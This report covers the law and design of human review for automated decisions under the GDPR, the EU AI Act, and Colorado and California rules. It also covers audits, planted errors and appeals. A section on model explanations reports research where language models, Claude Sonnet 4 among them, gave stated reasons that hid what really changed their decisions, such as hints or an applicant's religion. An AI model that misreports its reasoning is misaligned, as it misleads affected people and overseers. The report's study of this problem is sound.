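Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets that phrase. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy,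 contradicting that rating.

An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check what it disclosed.

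The CJEU requires the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could explain that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

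Organisations cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that their system is complicated. If they claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

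The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet when a language model makes the decision, because the explanation it generates may not reflect how it reached that decision. An employer that simply forwarded the model's explanation could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving reasons that don't match the decision.

### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems according to what the systems are for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include:

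- filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal;
- deciding admission to schools and universities, marking students' work, and detecting cheating during tests;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance;
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers both language models and older predictive models, but it doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims. A system that sets the price of a health policy is high-risk, but one used to deny claims for treatment apparently isn't, unless the insurer acts for a public authority. The list also omits content moderation, which the Digital Services Act regulates separately. It is unclear whether the list covers AI-writing detectors, because it mentions cheating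 "during tests" and many universities use detectors on coursework. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply in all these areas, but only to solely automated decisions.

A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Because a fit score evaluates a person's characteristics, an employer couldn't avoid the Act by arguing that a manager makes the final choice.

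Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

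These articles don't generally require the overseer to examine each case. An employer could appoint a well-trained manager with full authority to override the scores and still leave most low-scored applications unread. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU could have required individual checks in hiring too, at considerable cost to employers.

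Article 86 adds a right to explanation. Someone who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision need not be solely automated, so this right covers many people whom Article 22 leaves out. Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision or to human review of the old one.

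### New start dates for the AI Act

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force less than a week earlier and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment and education. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. AI embedded in regulated products, which may include some medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

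Danish Standards explains that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. This is a reasonable argument for delaying the detailed design rules, but a weaker one for delaying the duty to choose a competent overseer, which an employer could carry out without a technical standard.

The start date of the right to explanation is less certain. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, so an applicant might argue that the delay doesn't affect it. An employer could reply that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A court may have to decide, unless the question stops mattering when the delay ends in December 2027.

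Under the Act's transitional rules, a private company's system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind a scoring tool might well count as a significant change, while correcting minor faults probably would not.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new text would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Those conditions would be much the same as today's exceptions, but courts are likely to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

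Member states resisted this change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, explains that the compromise kept the prohibition. The compromise also clarified the contract exception in the preamble, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could make it. An employer with 300 applicants would then no longer lose the exception just because a manager had time to read the applications. It would still have to offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it.

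The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies as originally worded.

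EU law already goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through online platforms, such as drivers and couriers. The Platform Work Directive gives them human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems, as Ponce Del Castillo notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026). A platform can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Ponce Del Castillo warns that weakening the GDPR could still make it harder for these workers to get the evidence they need to challenge a decision.

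### Colorado's replacement law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal discrimination and credit reporting laws can apply to automated decisions, as the suits against Workday and Eightfold show, but states have written most of the rules aimed specifically at such decisions.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the older law was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

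SB 26-189 applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. The 2024 law counted decisions on employment, education, insurance and healthcare as consequential, and Morrison Foerster describes the new law's scope as still broad. Because the test is the technology's effect on the outcome, a decision can be covered even when a person makes it.

Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that the state's law requires an organisation to give notice before using the technology, explain individual decisions in plain language, let people correct their data, offer meaningful human review and keep records for three years. The state's attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

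Colorado's new, simpler law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). This is a considerable loss, because people who use their rights over individual decisions seldom uncover a bias that is visible only across many applicants, and ordinary discrimination law gives employers only an indirect reason to look for one.

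### California's test for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These decisions include granting or denying jobs, education, housing, loans and healthcare. The rules apply to companies above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, but not to public bodies or most non-profits.

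The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

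This definition is unusually precise. A manager with authority and training meets it only if they also analyse the relevant information. But the definition sets no minimum time, so a business could claim that a quick look was an analysis.

Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, on request, explain its logic and how they used the output. They must also generally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn it.

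A separate exception for hiring removes much of this protection from job applicants. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Its applicants would still receive notice and an explanation, but under these rules they couldn't insist that a person read their application.

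### Federal pre-emption

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, and the order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, also lists a Justice Department task force created to challenge such laws in court and a White House proposal from March 2026. It says that these steps put pressure on states, but that only Congress or a court can pre-empt state laws, meaning that federal law overrides them. According to GLACIS, neither had done so by June.

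Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules by early December 2026, so organisations should expect the Colorado and California duties to begin on 1 January. A court could still suspend or strike down a particular law, and a later act of Congress could override both states' rules.

The pressure may already have had some effect, even without pre-emption. Goodwin links Colorado's change of course to worries about overregulation, which it also sees in the administration's campaign and the EU's decision to delay the AI Act. However, Colorado's own legislature made the change, after a bipartisan committee recommended it.

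### The manager who rejects every low scorer

Suppose the 300 low-scored applicants had applied to a private employer. The manager can open every application and overrule every score, but only skims the list before rejecting everyone on it. The table shows how each law would probably apply if the employer and applicants were within that law's territory and the employer was large enough for California's rules.

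| Law | Does it reach these rejections? | What can the applicant demand? | Can a nominal reviewer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Probably, because a glance is not real involvement | An explanation, plus human intervention and a chance to contest if the contract or consent exception applies | No |
| EU AI Act (main duties from 2 December 2027) | Yes, because it covers tools that filter applicants | Notice that the employer uses the system, and an explanation of its role | No |
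| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Probably, because the scores materially influenced the outcome | An explanation, correction of data and human review | No |
| California's rules (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, because the manager didn't analyse the relevant information | Notice and an explanation, but perhaps no opt-out or appeal | No |

If none of Article 22's exceptions applied, the rejections would be unlawful even if the employer offered a review afterwards. The employer would probably reply that Article 22 doesn't apply because a manager made the decisions. The applicant could then complain to the national data protection authority, which can order the employer to produce its records. Applicants in California have less power, because only the state can enforce the rules on automated decisions.

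If the manager reads all 300 applications and weighs them instead of simply following the scores, the decisions could fall outside Article 22 and California's rules. The employer would still have to give the notice and explanation required by the AI Act once those duties apply, and Colorado's law would still apply if the scores materially influenced the manager's choices.

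## Designs for human review, explanation and appeal

Laws on automated decisions generally assume that people who can overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared this assumption with the evidence and concluded that it is mostly false. Of the 41 laws and policy documents Green reviewed from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

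### Green's critique of human oversight

A ban on solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add someone who merely approves the output. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people tend to override systems in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. Part of the difficulty is that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

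Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes flawed systems seem safe to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but let judges take the scores into account at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

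Oversight rules can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an unreliable system.

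### Replies to the critique

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and research on what helps them do so. Green's own article mentions a similar case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's mistakes.

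According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the research is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants with nothing at stake may check less carefully than professionals do, or more carefully because they know someone is studying them. This makes it harder to be confident about whether oversight works in real workplaces.

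Another reply is that oversight involves more than checking individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one patient's AI-written report, a developer might notice that the system's performance is declining and retrain it, and a compliance officer might use patients' complaints to order changes. Green would probably accept much of this, because the critique concerns people who judge a prediction when the system makes it.

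Green's claim about human ability now looks too general, since the Kenyan clinicians who decided first and then received a model's warnings made fewer errors than colleagues who received no warnings. It is harder to answer Green's argument about legitimacy, which is that even perfect checking would not justify a system that an organisation shouldn't use at all, such as police facial recognition.

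Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that people can oversee the algorithm. It would test that oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. A private employer or insurer has no equivalent of a city council, but a regulator could still require it to test its reviewers before relying on them.

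### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) turns these requirements into practical conditions and gives examples of what happens without them.

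| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can override the system without fear of punishment | Some Polish job centre managers discouraged or forbade staff to change a profiling system's results |
| Time | Reviewers have long enough for the judgment involved | Content moderators had seconds to assess flagged material |
| Expertise | Reviewers know the subject and the system's limits | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for domestic violence |
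| Intentions | Reviewers try to protect the people affected | Australian officials issued welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |
| Interface | The screen gives clear, relevant information and encourages critical thought | Polish job centre staff couldn't easily tell whether a result suited the person in front of them |
| Organisation | Managers treat review as a safeguard and investigate failures instead of blaming one person | Uber relied on a safety driver's attention without adequately ensuring it, and one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian |

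Human review can fail if any one of these conditions isn't met, even when the others are. The Polish staff had formal power to change results, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility can't be traced to a manager who doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

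An organisation can meet all six conditions on paper without knowing whether its reviewers catch mistakes. According to an external audit that the EDPS cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers rubber-stamped the recommendations or that the system was usually right. The designs below differ in how many errors they prevent and how well they help an organisation tell these explanations apart.

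### Judging the case before seeing the output

A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, though the dermatology doctors who answered first still corrected only about a third of the model's errors.

For each case, the organisation has a record of the reviewer's first answer, the system's answer and the final decision. These records are valuable even if the final decisions improve only a little, because the organisation can count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the system, which it couldn't do with only a log of approvals.

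Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's output fails if they already know the output. A recruiter who works through a list sorted by score can guess each candidate's score from their position, so the software must shuffle the files. Busy reviewers may also enter a quick placeholder and wait for the system's answer. An organisation could look for first answers entered within seconds, or sometimes withhold the system's answer so that the reviewer's first judgment is final.

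Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the system's output also take as long as they would without software. The organisation can save some of that time by finalising cases in which the reviewer and the system agree and sending only the disagreements to a second reviewer, but any mistake that the first reviewer and the system both make would get through.

### Automating only favourable decisions

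Several companies that handle medical requests say they let software approve requests but never refuse them. This design gives reviewers more time for the people whose requests might be refused. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 1,000 requests, or six minutes each. If software approves 700, the reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each of the remaining 300.

This benefit disappears if the organisation cuts the reviewers' hours instead. The organisation could mix in some unmarked requests that the software would have approved, so that reviewers don't treat every file as suspect.

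The design also relies on favourable decisions harming nobody. Renewing a prescription can be dangerous, and an employer that automatically advances 40 applicants to interview may leave no places for the rest. The design therefore suits decisions where places are unlimited and a mistaken approval is easy to correct.

A related design automates decisions only when the software's confidence is high. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. In experiments, limiting people to the proposed set improved accuracy on some tasks. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, so the system could still be wrong much more often for an unusual group of applicants.

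### Auditing a sample of all outcomes

An auditor can re-examine a random sample of decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed. The resulting error rate doesn't depend on who chose to appeal, as the share of appeals that succeed does. Suppose an insurer issued 10,000 refusals that nobody appealed, and auditors examine 400 of them at random and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%, so probably between 700 and 1,300 of the refusals were wrong.

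The audit itself corrects only the 40 errors it found, and by then the refusals have taken effect. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, in case the system works badly for one of them, and higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An insurer that samples some groups more heavily must adjust for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

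Auditors should not see the original decision until they have made their own. Otherwise they may defer to it as the first reviewer did, and the audit will underestimate the error rate.

### Planting known errors

Airport security software uses a method called Threat Image Projection. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The EDPS suggests adapting this to the review of automated decisions, partly to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

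The method also measures the catch rate directly. If an employer adds 50 invented applications with wrong scores to its recruiters' queue and the recruiters correct 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The employer should also add invented applications with correct scores, because a recruiter who changes every score would catch every planted error.

Planting errors to test reviewers gives misleading results if those errors are easier to spot than real ones. A recruiter may notice that the software gave a qualified surgeon a score of zero but miss a score that is slightly too low for someone with an unusual career. Errors that auditors found in past cases, with identifying details changed, make better test material. The employer must also prevent invented applications from taking a real applicant's place and remove them from its statistics.

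Managers could punish individual reviewers for catching too few errors, which would encourage reviewers to override correct outputs. If most reviewers miss the same errors, they probably need more time or better information.

### Sending appeals to someone new

The EDPS distinguishes two ways of having a second person check a decision. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, each person judges the case without knowing the other's answer. An appeal is more independent if it uses the parallel method, with a new reviewer who starts from the file and the appellant's evidence.

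Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people and the first reviewer corrects 30 of the refusals. If the other 70 people all appeal and an independent reviewer also catches 30% of the errors, that reviewer corrects another 21. A reviewer who defers to the first decision corrects none. If only 18% of the 70 appeal, as with the nursing facility denials, the independent reviewer corrects only about four.

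Reviewers who aren't told the original decision can usually guess it, since people seldom appeal a decision in their favour. An organisation could hide the original decision by mixing appeals with audit cases, some originally approved and others refused. A new reviewer who reads the same incomplete file may also repeat the original mistake, so appellants must be able to add evidence. It is hard for them to choose that evidence without knowing why the system refused them.

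### Why a model's stated reason is a poor basis for appeal

The reason a language model gives for a decision may not reflect how it made the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains that a model generates this reason by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. A rejected applicant may therefore spend an appeal disproving a reason that had little effect on the decision.

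Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* did this with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

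Young then tested 12 newer or comparable open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, presenting some hints as a Stanford professor's opinion and others as coming from a stolen answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, compared with its earlier 39%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses by a different method gave an overall rate of 83%, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

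The difference between a model's working and its final answer matters more for appeals. In a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include everything, so leaving out the hint need not be an attempt to hide it. But an organisation that sends applicants only the model's final explanation could leave out the most useful evidence.

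A model's stated reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on ordinary test questions, though less often in reasoning models than in others.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's gender or formal writing style. They made two versions of each application, with and without the detail, and compared seven models' decisions on the two versions. They reported a detail if it had a statistically significant effect and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

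Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the debt was too high for the applicant's income, but its reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. The rejected applicant would naturally have appealed with evidence about debts and income. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

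Some of the effects had nothing to do with protected groups. Two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without giving tone as a reason. Applicants would be unlikely to suspect this, and discrimination law might not help them.

### Evidence that explanations are still useful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The 18 models tested were given questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then asked about a similar patient who differed in one or two details. Five other language models predicted the second answer, both with and without seeing the explanation of the first.

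The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the observers' original accuracy and perfect prediction. A model's own explanation also helped observers more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

In 5–15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

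The two studies are compatible because explanations can be informative on average and still omit a factor that changed one person's result. Mayne and colleagues warn that their average result may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. An appeal reviewer should therefore treat the model's stated reason as a hypothesis to test.

### Rerunning a case with one fact changed

If the organisation has kept the exact input, instructions, model version and settings, a reviewer can run the case again with one fact changed. This tests whether that fact affects the decision, without relying on the model's stated reason. One rerun is enough if the system always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model's answers can vary, so the reviewer may need many reruns.

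Suppose an employer's model rejects an applicant for "insufficient experience", and she suspects the real reason was a line in her résumé about a year of medical leave. The reviewer changes the line to say she took a year of ordinary employment leave, without mentioning health, and runs both versions through the model.

| Runs of each version | Accepted with medical leave | Accepted with ordinary leave | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
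|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | Too little evidence |
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) | 20 points | −10 to 50 points |
| 200 | 62 (31%) | 98 (49%) | 18 points | 9 to 27 points |

The single rerun looks like proof, but it isn't. If the wording made no difference and the model accepted either version 31% of the time, the first run would be a rejection and the second an acceptance in 0.69 × 0.31 = 21% of such tests. Twenty runs of each version are still consistent with no effect. After 200, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The approximate interval comes from

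difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and n is the number of runs of each version.

The test also shows that the model would have accepted the original résumé 31% of the time. The rejection was partly due to chance, which is a reason for a person to decide the case even if the medical leave had made no difference.

Changing a fact in a line can also alter the line's length or tone, so the reviewer should try a harmless edit of similar size for comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check their edits for such side effects, and it removed 42% of the details they had planned to test. A reviewer who tests 20 facts should also expect one to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Dividing 5% by 20 gives a stricter threshold of 0.25%, which the result in the example still meets.

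Some organisations set their models to give the most likely answer every time. Repeated runs would then vary little, but a slight rewording might still reverse the decision. For these models, the reviewer should test both versions with many rewordings that keep the meaning, instead of rerunning the same text.

Rerunning the model with a fact changed can show that the fact affects the decision in this case, but not whether using it was unlawful or which applicant deserved the job. It can also miss facts that matter only in combination. Reruns are impossible once the supplier withdraws the model, so contracts should require the supplier to keep each version available until the time for appeals has passed.

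### What the affected person needs

A working appeal has to give the person enough information to find a mistake and someone with the power to correct it. The main elements are:

- **Notice.** The person learns, at the time of the decision, what the outcome was, that software made or influenced it, and how to challenge it.
- **The input used.** They can see the text and data the system received, including any transcription, summary or information from elsewhere. A missing diagnosis or misread date is often the easiest error to prove, because it requires no knowledge of how the model works.
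- **The model version.** The decision record identifies the exact model and settings. Most people won't understand these details, but an expert or regulator needs them to rerun the case.
- **The criteria.** The person learns which requirements the system applied and which it considered unmet. If publishing the full instructions would help people cheat, the organisation can give them to an independent reviewer instead.
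- **A reachable reviewer.** A person who took no part in the original decision accepts new evidence, can change the result, and can be contacted without going through a chatbot that may close the case.
- **A deadline.** The person has enough time to appeal, and the organisation must answer by a fixed date. The rules also state what happens if it doesn't, such as continuing an existing benefit until it replies.
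- **A remedy.** A successful appeal restores what the person lost as far as possible. The organisation also corrects its records and informs anyone to whom it sent the wrong result.

The right remedy depends on how quickly the decision causes harm. A platform can restore a suspended account, but an employer can't easily give someone a job it has already filled. The employer could offer compensation or an interview for the next vacancy, but it is better to correct the error before filling the job.

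### What review costs

Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 requests a year and its software would approve 7,000 of them. A careful review takes 10 minutes, an appeal takes 30, and 2% of people who are refused appeal.

| Design | Cases | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges every case first | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| A person judges only the cases the software doesn't approve | 3,000 | 500 |
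| Audit of a random sample of all outcomes | 400 | 67 |
| Planted cases | 100 | 17 |
| Appeals, if every reviewed case ends in refusal | 60 | 30 |

The measures other than judging every case would take 614 hours in total, or 37% of the time needed for full review. This estimate leaves out the work of preparing planted cases, keeping secure records and rerunning decisions. Computing would probably be a small part of the added expense. If one run cost a cent, the 400 runs in the medical leave example would cost $4.

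Relying on appeals alone would take only 30 hours, but wrongly refused people who don't appeal would bear the cost of the mistakes instead.

### Protecting people who never appeal

Green objects that a right to human review after the decision requires people to seek help once they have been harmed, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Better notices and simpler forms can help some of them, but not someone who is too ill to reply or who reasonably believes a false explanation.

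The most direct protection is to have a person examine every refusal before it takes effect. If that would cost too much, the organisation can automatically send a person the refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those near a threshold or where repeated runs disagree. It should also send a random sample of the rest, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Organisations can also use one person's successful appeal to find others with the same problem, even if those people don't know that anything went wrong. If the applicant in the example proves that medical leave lowered her chances, the employer can search its records for every rejected applicant who mentioned it. If it finds 240 among 3,000 rejections, it can rerun their applications with the wording changed and have recruiters reconsider those whose chances improve substantially.

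Searching for similar cases works only if the organisation looks for the cause of the error. An employer that quietly reverses one rejection to close a complaint leaves other rejections caused by the same error in place. A regulator could prevent this by requiring organisations to record why each appeal succeeded, check for similar cases and report how many decisions they changed as a result.
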